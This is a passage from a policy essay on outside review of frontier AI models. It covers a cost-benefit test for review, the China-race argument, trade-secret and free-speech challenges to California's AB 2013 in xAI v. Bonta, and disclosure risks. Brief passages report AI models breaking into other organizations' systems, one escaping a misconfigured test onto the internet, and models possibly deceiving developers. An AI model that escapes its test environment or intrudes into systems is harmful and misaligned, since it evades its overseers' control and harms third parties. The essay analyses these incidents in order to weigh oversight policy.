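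These decisions weaken the claim that a delay of a few weeks would ruin a leading developer. Anthropic's postponement is 1.5 times as long as the government's 30-day limit. However, a company that delays its own model can choose a convenient time and end the delay if a competitor gets too close, while a legal deadline allows neither. The pauses also suggest that developers sometimes find good reasons of their own to wait, and a review that runs during such a pause adds no delay.

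### When the benefits of review exceed its costs

Whether a review is worth having depends on how often it prevents harm and how much it costs in money and time. A simple test puts these together. Review pays when

p × e × H > C + d × B

where:

- p is the chance that a model has a fault serious enough to cause great harm
- e is the share of such faults that reviewers catch in time
- H is the harm that one of these faults would do
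- C is the cost of the review
- d is the time by which the review delays the release
- B is the benefit that people lose for each unit of delay

The left side is the expected harm that review would prevent. B counts only the benefit the new model adds over the old one, including users' gains as well as the developer's profit.

All figures in the table below are illustrative. Nobody has measured most of these quantities for frontier AI, and the example only shows how the result depends on them. The delay d is in weeks, and B is the loss per week.

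| Case | p | e | H | C | d | B | Harm prevented | Total cost | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 25% | $10 billion | $5 million | 4 | $4 million | $25 million | $21 million | Yes, barely |
| The new model is far more useful | 1% | 25% | $10 billion | $5 million | 4 | $100 million | $25 million | $405 million | No |
| As above, but the release doesn't wait | 1% | 25% | $10 billion | $5 million | 0 | $100 million | $25 million | $5 million | Yes |
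| As above, but reviewers catch very little | 1% | 4% | $10 billion | $5 million | 0 | $100 million | $4 million | $5 million | No |
| Four-week wait, much greater harm | 1% | 25% | $200 billion | $5 million | 4 | $100 million | $500 million | $405 million | Yes |

In the example, the result is most sensitive to the value of the time lost, and the fee rarely changes it. If the new model were worth an extra dollar a week to each of 100 million users, a delay would cost them $100 million a week. At that rate, with the same chances as in the first row, a four-week wait is worthwhile only if a serious fault would do more than $162 billion of harm. Very few cyberattacks could do that much damage, though a pandemic could.

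If the release doesn't have to wait, the only cost left is that of the audit itself, C, and the main question is whether reviewers can find anything. With the starting figures for p and H, a $5 million audit is worth its cost if it catches more than one serious fault in 20. Opponents who say that auditors have no reliable standards are in effect arguing that e, the share of serious faults an audit catches, is close to zero. If they are right, the audit is worth its cost only if the estimated danger is extreme.

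The events of 2026 are mixed evidence about p and H. According to KTVU's list of incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed between July and September that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, so serious faults are evidently not rare. But Baker Botts observed in November that none of the incidents reported by the leading laboratories had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Supporters of review have to argue that more capable models will do much greater harm than these did, which is plausible but can't be checked against past cases.

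The test also leaves out several effects. A company that expects a review may fix problems beforehand, so counting only the faults a review catches would understate its value. A favorable report may make customers careless, which would reduce that value. Testing can also cause accidents. During a cybersecurity test by an outside firm, Irregular, a misconfiguration let Meta's model get onto the internet and hack another company. The test also leaves out competition between countries. If a delay raises the chance of losing a technological lead by r, and losing it would do harm L, then r × L should be counted against review. L could be enormous, so r × L might outweigh everything else even if r is very small. The China argument can therefore seem decisive, which is why it is important to ask how large r is.

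### How companies have used the China argument

American companies were using competition with China as an argument against regulation years before anyone proposed to audit frontier AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2018, when Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate after a scandal over the company's handling of personal data. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. Transformer covers AI policy, and its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, works on catastrophic risks, so it is closer to the supporters of regulation than to the industry.

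The same argument appeared in the campaign against SB 1047. a16z financed a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 suggestions to the federal government for a national AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and a16z launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. Its stated aims include opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

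Companies have also cited competition with China to argue for government action, sometimes for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China can't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, wants looser controls and says that America wins by sharing its technology. Since both sides of the export dispute use the China argument, it can't settle the dispute over outside review without much more evidence. The argument may still be true even though lobbyists find it useful, and some of the people who make it are plainly sincere.

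### The postponed executive order

President Trump used this argument on May 21, 2026, when he called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. AP's *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

The order was less strict than some accounts suggest. Most of it concerned the government's own defenses against AI-assisted hacking. Frazier and Rozenshtein explain that the part on outside review invited developers to let federal agencies and selected partners examine powerful models before release, so that those reviewers could find and fix software weaknesses the models might exploit. Participation was voluntary, and the draft explicitly stated that it created no licensing or approval requirement.

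David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly indicated earlier that week that he would not oppose this arrangement. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), he then told the president that voluntary vetting would in practice become a licensing system. His prediction has some merit, because a developer that wants government contracts may find it hard to refuse, and legislators can later make a voluntary program mandatory. But Sacks was objecting to a review that any company could decline, so his objection would apply to almost any government role in testing models.

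The postponement lasted 12 days. On June 2 the White House issued a nearly identical order. The one change Lennett identifies in the review itself is that the maximum period of government access before release to other partners fell from 90 days to 30. The critics may well have won that reduction, but the published accounts don't establish it.

The government found a way to slow a release even without binding rules. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that later in June the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved one customer at a time. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that dropping the order would leave officials to obtain access case by case, with no stable rules, and that a serious attack could then provoke hasty and excessive regulation. They accept that a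 90-day wait is a real drawback in a fast-moving race, but think it is justified. Frazier had already called for a similar trial period. Their argument suggests a better comparison than Trump's, between review with a time limit and informal requests without one. The informal requests may delay American models for longer.

### How a review compares with the American lead

Whether a delay would let China overtake the United States depends on the size of the American lead. In his November essay, Amodei estimated that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, while the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur. Amodei runs one of those companies, so he is well informed but has a stake in the question, and others could measure the gap differently.

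A single 30-day delay would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead. The original 90 days would have used up between a quarter and a half, which makes the concern about the first draft easier to understand. These fractions hold only if Chinese developers lose no time and every American company uses the full period.

They also assume, often wrongly, that a delayed release delays research. A company can start training its next model while reviewers examine the finished one. Every American model might then come out a month late, but the lead would shrink by only one month in total. If work on each model couldn't begin until its predecessor passed review, the delays would add up, and six 30-day delays would eliminate a six-month lead. A delayed release also delays revenue, which leaves the company less to spend on computing for its next model.

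The China argument is therefore much stronger against some proposals than others. A yearly audit that doesn't delay releases gives a rival almost no time to catch up, and a short examination before release gives it a few weeks. Rules that control internal work could give it much longer. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would allow the government's testing center to limit how fast a developer's models improve. A country that did this alone would be deliberately giving up some of its lead.

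Amodei's position shows that concern about China doesn't rule out support for review. He wrote in November that democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he opposes a complete halt to development for that reason. In the same essay, he called for mandatory testing, a slower pace, and power for the authorities to block the training of models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. The small gaps between American companies help explain why he wants a law. A developer that waits six weeks on its own may fall behind an American competitor long before a Chinese company catches up. A rule for all American developers removes much of that risk, though it doesn't restrain developers in China.

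Other policies may affect the lead more than a month of review. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending its H200 chips to China. Sacks has defended such sales by arguing that Chinese AI should run on American hardware. But an official who permits them has to explain why a voluntary 90-day review would endanger American leadership more. Theft could also erase a lead faster than any review.

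### Abiri's criticism

The most sustained attack on the China argument is by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing and asks whether deregulation would make them safer. In his view it would do so only if three assumptions held:

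- A country that moves faster gains a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow innovation considerably.
- A faster, unregulated country is more secure overall.

Abiri rejects all three. On the lasting lead, he cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two in 13 months. He argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for a lead that disappears so quickly. On innovation, he points to companies that say good rules make development easier, and to research on environmental regulation. On security, which his title refers to, he argues that when each country drops its safeguards for fear of the other, both end up exposed to the same cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable systems, and neither gains an advantage that makes up for it.

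Abiri also describes the same pressure in China. In 2023 the Chinese government dropped a plan to require a license for every generative AI service, and he cites scholars who attribute its leniency partly to competition. But developers there still have to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and follow strict content rules. So American developers would not be racing against unregulated rivals, even if the Chinese rules are aimed more at political control than at catastrophic risk.

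The best reply to Abiri begins with the point that a lead as small as his figures suggest can be a reason for more haste, because a short delay is more likely to eliminate it. A lead also doesn't have to last long to matter. AI systems have begun to help build their successors, and a country that is a few months ahead when this work speeds up could gain a permanent lead. Abiri's percentages are also differences in test scores, which can be close even when one country is well ahead in time. Amodei's estimate of six to 12 months, made more than a year later, suggests that the United States still has a lead to lose.

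His evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion that regulation helps innovation. One of the reviews he cites, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That is a good reason to doubt predictions of disaster, but it doesn't show that rules speed up development. Pollution controls on factories may also be a poor guide to tests of AI models. And few opponents of audits hold the view he attacks, that a month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk. Many would accept some rules but doubt that a particular one is worth the time.

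The reply does not answer Abiri's third point, however. A few months' lead is valuable to a country only if it can control the system it has built. If a powerful model might deceive its developer or help criminals make a weapon, building it first without adequate checks could harm the leading country before it harms anyone else. The reply is strongest against review that would stop one country's developers from training new models while others continue, and much weaker against an audit that runs alongside their work.

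## Are trade secrets and free speech good grounds for refusing disclosure?

American companies claim two legal rights to refuse disclosure under AI laws. They say that their trade secrets are property, which the state can't take without paying, and that freedom of speech includes the freedom to say nothing about how they build their products. A developer with such a right would not have to show that the harm of disclosure outweighs the benefits, as critics who predict delay must.

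### What counts as a trade secret

*Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race* (Villasenor, 2025) quotes the federal definition of a trade secret, which has two main conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be worth money because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Nearly every state uses similar wording.

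Almost any kind of information can meet these conditions. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists model weights, training data, research ideas and knowledge of what doesn't work. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability could qualify. Often nobody tests a claim of secrecy until it reaches a court, so until then the company decides what its secrets are.

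General statements are harder to protect as trade secrets than detailed ones. A bakery can keep its recipe secret, but it would struggle to claim that its use of flour is a secret, because competitors couldn't do anything with that information. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI. A developer's method of filtering its training data may be secret, but the developer can disclose that it filters the data without revealing the method.

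### How publication can take property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data in order to sell its pesticides, and Congress later allowed the agency to publish some of the data. Monsanto argued that this destroyed its property, because data that anyone can read is no longer a trade secret.

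The Court agreed in part. Its answer depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data:

- From 1972 to 1978 the law had promised confidentiality. Publishing data from those years would be a taking.
- After 1978 the law warned companies that the agency might disclose their data. Monsanto submitted it anyway, so publication would take nothing from it.
- Before 1972 the law had promised nothing either way. The Court found no taking here, because a company in such a closely regulated industry should have known that the government might come to favor disclosure.

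The Court did not block publication, even of the data from the middle period, because Monsanto could sue for compensation. A successful takings claim may therefore cost the state money without stopping the disclosure.

Some lower courts have gone further. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients where this could reduce health risks. Hattingh explains that although nobody had promised Philip Morris secrecy, the court thought the company could expect it because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. It is still unclear how far an AI company can rely on such an expectation.

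### The case for secrecy

John Villasenor, a professor of law and engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued to a House subcommittee in May 2025 that companies that invest in new AI systems need trade secrets to have a fair chance of competing. If a company spends a year finding a cheaper way to train a model and then has to publish the method, its rivals get it for free and can charge less because they have no research costs to recover. The next company with a promising idea may decide that the research isn't worth paying for.

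According to Villasenor, even companies that call their models open typically release the weights but keep back more valuable information, such as their data and methods. He also thought mandatory disclosure would hurt American companies most, because they lead the field and have more for others to copy. Foreign governments that write disclosure rules have less reason to care about that loss.

Villasenor objected most strongly to rules that make companies reveal the inner workings of a system before anyone has found a fault in it. After an accident, investigators know what they are looking for and can ask for the relevant records. A law passed in advance has to require a lot of information, most of which may be useful only to competitors. He was also wary of giving secrets to the government, since hackers could steal them from its databases.

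He did accept some disclosure, however. He said when the government needs a company's secrets to enforce a rule, it should expressly promise to keep them confidential. He also said companies should not use secrecy to escape liability for harm. In a lawsuit, outside experts can examine a company's source code under a protective order, which forbids them to reveal what they see. He warned that companies can claim too much as secret, for example to stop engineers from leaving to start their own firms.

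Villasenor did not estimate how much disclosure would discourage research, and the effect must depend on what a company has to disclose. A rival can do much more with a training method than with the number of outside testers who examined a model or the date of an accident.

### *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, has brought these arguments to court. It is challenging California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data they use to build generative AI systems. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the 12 topics a summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information. The developer must also say whether it bought or licensed the data, whether and why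 it cleaned it, and when it collected it. It may give ranges instead of exact sizes.

The law covers systems released since January 2022. It exempts those used only for security, aircraft or national defense, but, unlike California's SB 53, it has no exemption for trade secrets.

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the duty began, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law while the case continued. To get one, a company has to show, among other things, that it is likely to win.

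In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning and refining them, are trade secrets. xAI argues that a competitor that knew the sources could get the same data, and one that knew the sizes could work out how much it was missing. The cleaning methods would show which data xAI thinks most useful. For legal data, the motion suggests, most developers might use court websites, but one that also used less obvious sources could train a better legal model. In another hypothetical, OpenAI learns that xAI trained on an important dataset that OpenAI lacks, and promptly acquires it.

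xAI then argued that publication would take its property in either of two ways. The first is an outright seizure, since an owner's right to keep others out is central to property and a published secret keeps nobody out. The second is a "regulatory taking", in which a rule interferes with property so severely that the state should pay. Courts decide this by looking at the owner's loss, the nature of the government's action and the owner's reasonable expectations. xAI said that it had started building models in the spring of 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill, and had no reason to expect it.

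Hattingh doubts both arguments. He knows of no one who has won a case by claiming that disclosure of a trade secret was an outright seizure, and he thinks a high-level summary is unlikely to contain a secret. On expectations, he points out that California already makes companies disclose the chemicals in cleaning products, cookware and pesticides. AI was a new industry in 2023, with no tradition of secrecy about summaries of training data, and a company entering it could have expected regulation.

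The dates of xAI's models weaken its claim further. The company released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after the governor signed AB 2013. Under *Monsanto*, it would be hard for xAI to claim surprise about data collected after the law was enacted. The claim is stronger for Grok-1, released in November 2023, and for companies whose models date from 2022.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but found that xAI had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors' in ways that deserve protection. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry".

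A company can describe a trade secret to a court in detail without making it public, because courts can keep such evidence confidential. xAI therefore had a way to be more specific, and it had itself cited a protective order that a court issued in a case against OpenAI.

Bernal was more receptive to the free-speech claim. He wrote that xAI had "demonstrated a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). That was not enough for an injunction, and he thought he had too little information to go further. He reached a similar conclusion on xAI's third claim, that AB 2013 is unconstitutionally vague. xAI had complained that it couldn't tell whether its summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. The order leaves the law in force without deciding whether it is constitutional.

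xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Three judges usually hear such appeals. When the panel heard this one on November 18, it seemed skeptical of xAI and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported.

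Those decisions don't guarantee a win for California. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. At the xAI hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by November 28. Its ruling may settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and Bernal has paused the main case until the court rules.

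### What other companies' compliance shows

OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without going to court. Many of xAI's critics take this as evidence that the law doesn't force anyone to reveal secrets. They argue that if similar companies can comply, xAI has to explain why it is different.

xAI's own conduct supports the critics. In a footnote to its motion, xAI said that it had already posted a limited summary that did not reveal its trade secrets. It feared that California would find this summary insufficient and demand more. So all three companies have published something under the law, and none has pointed to any damage from what it published.

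The evidence is weaker if the summaries lack the detail the law requires. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, described OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries as high-level and general, OpenAI's "particularly so". According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary lists broad sources, such as public material, partner data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. An illustrator who wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained on her drawings would learn very little from it.

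When Sokhansanj wrote in January, the attorney general had not said how much detail the law requires. If he accepts summaries like OpenAI's, xAI loses most of its trade-secret claim, because it can be equally vague. If he demands much more, nobody has published a summary that detailed, so the existing ones can't show whether it would do harm.

The less detail a summary contains, the more easily California can defend its law against a trade-secret claim, but the harder it is to argue that the public benefits. The state's lawyers say that the summaries are only high-level descriptions, and that they help people compare systems and find the sources of bias. A summary that named a developer's main datasets, but not the proportions in which it mixed them, might fit both claims. xAI would still object, because it considers the names of its sources trade secrets.

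The lack of a lawsuit also does not prove that OpenAI and Anthropic lost nothing. They may have decided that a small loss would cost less than a long court case, or that suing would look bad. A newer company that competes by finding unusual data could also have more to lose than they do, but xAI would have to prove that this is true in its case, and so far it has not.

### Whether disclosure is compelled speech

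The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. It protects companies as well as people, and it can cover statements of fact. How much the government must prove depends on the kind of speech, and the parties disagree about which of the following tests applies to AB 2013.

| Test | What California would have to show | Position in the case |
|---|---|---|
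| Strict scrutiny | The state has a compelling interest, and the law is tightly fitted to it | xAI asks for this test |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The state has a substantial interest, and the law demands no more than it needs to | Judge Bernal applied it |
| *Zauderer* test | The required statement is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a legitimate interest, and not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters ask for it |

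The most lenient First Amendment test for required disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to mention those costs. A business has little interest in withholding plain facts about what it sells, and its customers have a strong interest in hearing them.

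xAI relies on cases in which judges were much stricter. In one, the Supreme Court struck down a duty on professional fundraisers to tell donors what share of earlier gifts had actually reached charities. That was a plain fact too. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided in 2024, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate certain kinds of content. The judges held that such reports were not commercial speech.

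A summary of training data looks more like commercial speech, because it describes a product. Supporters of AB 2013 compare such a summary to the ingredients on a food label, as Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) do in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*. Rashkovich's organization, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed a brief against xAI. The food-label comparison is fair about the kind of information disclosed, but shoppers understand "contains peanuts" far better than they would a list of datasets.

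xAI's answer is that consumers care about how a model performs and can't judge its data, so only competitors benefit. This underestimates what other readers could do with the information. Hattingh notes that researchers could use the sources to look for biases or to check whether a model had trained on the questions in its own tests, which would make its scores misleading. But a vague summary wouldn't let them do it. Whitmer and Rashkovich cite researchers who found child sexual abuse material in a well-known set of training images. Those researchers had access to the dataset itself, which AB 2013 doesn't require anyone to publish.

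xAI also claims that AB 2013 discriminates between viewpoints, because it exempts security and defense systems and because legislators hoped that the summaries would help people identify bias. Sokhansanj considers the point about exemptions weak and observes that the law doesn't ask developers anything about bias. The argument would be stronger if California required companies to say whether their models were politically fair, since people disagree about what fairness means.

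xAI has asked the courts to limit *Zauderer* to advertising that might deceive people, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that this could endanger disclosure laws in finance, public health and environmental protection. His warning gives judges a good reason to look for a narrower ruling, though it doesn't prove xAI wrong about the First Amendment.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling could also reach California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These laws let companies redact trade secrets, so xAI's property argument is much less of a threat to them. Redaction wouldn't answer the free-speech argument, which doesn't depend on whether the information is secret. Even intermediate scrutiny would make it easier for companies to sue. Lawfare notes that Bernal's review was already stricter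 than the review courts have traditionally applied to regulatory disclosure laws.

A state could make a stronger case for a safety law than for AB 2013, because the public has a greater interest in preventing mass deaths than in comparing chatbots. The state could defend a duty to report an accident under any of the three tests. A duty to publish opinions about contested future risks would be easier to attack, because those opinions might not count as purely factual.

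### Why confidential access is different

Even if xAI is right that its dataset sources are trade secrets and that California can't make it publish them without compensating the company, an auditor or official could still read them in confidence, unless showing a secret to one trustworthy outsider does as much damage as publishing it.

A company can share a trade secret with an auditor who has a duty of confidentiality without destroying its secrecy. Trade-secret law requires owners to take reasonable measures to protect their secrets, and companies routinely share them with employees who promise not to reveal them. xAI cites its own employees' confidentiality agreements as proof that its datasets are still secret. It also criticizes AB 2013 for giving it no way to mark information as confidential, and suggests that reports from "outside certifiers" who test a model's effectiveness would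 help consumers more than information about its data. xAI did not say that the law should require such tests, but its objection to publishing data is partly an argument for outside review.

The free-speech objection is also weaker when an auditor reads a company's existing records, because the company doesn't have to tell the public anything. The company might still claim that written reports to an agency are compelled speech, and the Ninth Circuit doesn't need to decide that question in a case about publication.

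Lawmakers can choose among several arrangements that give outsiders access while protecting secrets:

- **Non-disclosure duties.** A contract or statute forbids the reviewer to reveal or use what it learns. The main weakness is that a reviewer can't forget a good idea. Villasenor explains that engineers may take their general knowledge and skill to a new employer, though not its secret algorithms, and the line will be just as hard to draw for auditors. A ban on working for a competitor for a year or two afterward would help.
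- **On-site inspection.** The reviewer reads documents at the company and takes nothing away, as the Illinois law allows developers to insist. This answers Villasenor's worry about government databases, since no new copy exists for anyone to steal. But checking complicated records without notes is slow, and reviewers may miss contradictions between documents they read days apart.
- **Redaction with reasons.** California and Illinois already let developers remove secrets from published documents if they explain why. Readers can see where something is missing, but they can't judge whether the company had a good reason to remove it.
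- **A regulator's right to the unredacted text.** An official can compare the public version with the original. A company that expects this has less reason to hide embarrassing facts among its secrets. The agency needs a secure place to keep what it receives and an exemption from public-records requests.

Confidential access helps when the person who receives the information can act on it for the public, such as an official who can order a company to fix a fault. It does little for an illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on her work, a limit that supporters of confidential access sometimes overlook. Hattingh accepts that disclosure to regulators could serve some of the public interest behind AB 2013, but consumers can't use information that only the attorney general has seen to choose between products.

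This is also why a trade-secret objection to a public summary of training data can be reasonable when the same objection to a confidential safety audit is not. An opponent of audits has to name the secret, explain how the auditor might leak or misuse it, and say why none of the protections above would be enough. Mowshowitz reports that companies found it expensive and difficult to give embedded evaluators full access, which suggests that the protections are a burden. But a company can reduce that burden by preparing secure facilities in advance, and it already has to protect the same files from its own employees.

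### Who checks the redactions

Redaction clauses create a different danger, that companies will remove too much. The law defines trade secrets so broadly that a developer can usually find an argument for withholding something inconvenient. Hattingh examined draft transparency laws in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois in September 2025 and found that none let anyone formally contest a redaction. All but California's let the attorney general request the full text, but none required the attorney general to do so or explained what to do with the text afterward. The Michigan and Illinois drafts would have auditors check redactions, but Hattingh doubts that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or the legal expertise to dispute a claim of secrecy.

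Honest redactions can be a problem too. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new and very efficient safety test that a competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact its whole description of the test. The public would then know that the company had tested its model but could not judge whether the test was any good.

Hattingh's main proposal is a public-interest exception. A developer could not redact a trade secret if disclosure was "necessary to reasonably inform the public about the nature and extent of catastrophic risks", or about how the company manages them. It could still withhold information on other grounds, such as national security, and the law could specify that model weights always stay secret. He would also require developers to send their redactions and reasons to the attorney general. If the attorney general disagreed, the company could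 defend itself or suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish a corrected version.

There are precedents for limiting trade-secret claims. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals let the government challenge a company's claim of secrecy and let the public petition for a challenge. California already excludes certain health and safety data from trade-secret protection.

The exception could be a taking of property, because it would make companies publish information even when everyone agreed that it was a valuable trade secret. The Massachusetts tobacco law did much the same and failed in court, although the state was trying to protect people's health. An AI company could cite that case and argue that it had invested in its tests expecting them to stay private.

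Hattingh argues that legislators should act before companies can reasonably expect secrecy. *Monsanto* supports him, because the company lost its claim to data that it submitted after Congress had warned it about disclosure. States could also make publication a condition of some benefit, such as protection from certain lawsuits, or offer compensation. But since he wrote, California and Illinois have enacted their redaction clauses, and each year under them gives companies a better reason to expect secrecy. A state that adopts the exception now would be safest applying it only to tests and methods that companies develop after the change.

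The exception could also backfire. Developers decide how much detail to include in their safety frameworks, so one that feared losing a secret could describe its tests so vaguely that there was nothing to redact. Legislators could prevent this by specifying what a description of a safety test must include, but that would require agreement on what good testing is, which opponents of mandatory review say doesn't yet exist.

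## Would disclosure help attackers?

Protecting trade secrets mainly protects a company's profits, but developers also argue that secrecy keeps the public safe, because criminals and hostile governments could use what a company reveals. The California and Illinois laws allow redactions to protect public safety as well as trade secrets.

The argument has two versions. The publication argument is that attackers can learn from published details what is possible and how to do it. The leak argument applies even if nobody publishes anything, because every reviewer who sees a model or a document is another person who could lose it, sell it or get hacked. California's trade groups used the leak argument in 2025 to object to sending confidential risk summaries to the state. Villasenor (2025), in *Safeguarding innovation and trade secrets in American AI leadership*, similarly warned that overly broad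 reporting rules "would open the door to economic espionage".

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

The publication argument became well known in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text it was given. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release a much smaller version and a technical paper, but not the full model's weights, training code or dataset. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam on a large scale. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, were among the announcement's authors.

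OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could reproduce its work. Over the next nine months it released larger versions in stages and let selected partners study the biggest ones early. By August it knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. One of OpenAI's partners showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But when OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while acknowledging that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

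This result fits several explanations. The danger may have been exaggerated, the delay may have given people time to prepare, or the misuse may have gone unnoticed. EFF, a digital rights group, complained at the time about the risks of hinting at dangers without giving evidence. Still, OpenAI had said it was delaying for safety and named the kinds of misuse it feared, so others could look for them.

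OpenAI's reasons were harder to check four years later. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training methods, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI did publish a long system card on risks such as disinformation and cyberattacks. It also committed to independent auditing and planned to share technical details with more outsiders, who would advise it on how to weigh secrecy against scientific openness. So OpenAI thought it could withhold details from the public and still share them with reviewers.

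When a company cites both safety and competition as reasons for withholding a detail, outsiders can't tell from the decision which reason mattered. If critics show that the detail is useless to criminals, the company can answer that it is useful to competitors, and if competitors already know it, the company can cite safety instead. Outsiders may also defer more to the safety reason than to the commercial one because it sounds more public-spirited.

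OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, that the secrecy around GPT-4 was mainly due to competition. In an interview with The Verge, quoted on downes.ca, he called safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more powerful.

Without such a statement, outsiders can look for signs of a company's motive in what it withholds and for how long. A security secret is worth keeping for as long as dangerous people lack it, even after competitors have learned it and it has lost its commercial value. A company worried about attackers would also withhold instructions for getting past its safeguards, even if no competitor would pay for them.

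Companies still mix security and trade secrecy as reasons for withholding information. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with could decide what to publish. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not ask to approve whole reports. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that the information companies value most can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Readers can't tell from a redaction marked "confidential" whether the company is hiding something from criminals or from competitors. Security claims would be easier to check if developers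 gave a reason for each redaction, as California and Illinois already ask them to in published documents.

### When publication helps defenders more

Many of the people who wanted OpenAI to release GPT-2 borrowed their reasoning from computer security. Researchers who find a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers can exploit before the maker has a fix, usually warn the maker privately, then publish so that everyone knows to install the fix. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing GPT-2, although its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so.

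Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether this reasoning works for AI. They asked whether a publication does more for people who want to misuse a technology or for people trying to stop them. Its value to attackers depends on two things:

- **Whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway.** They might discover it themselves or get it from other attackers.
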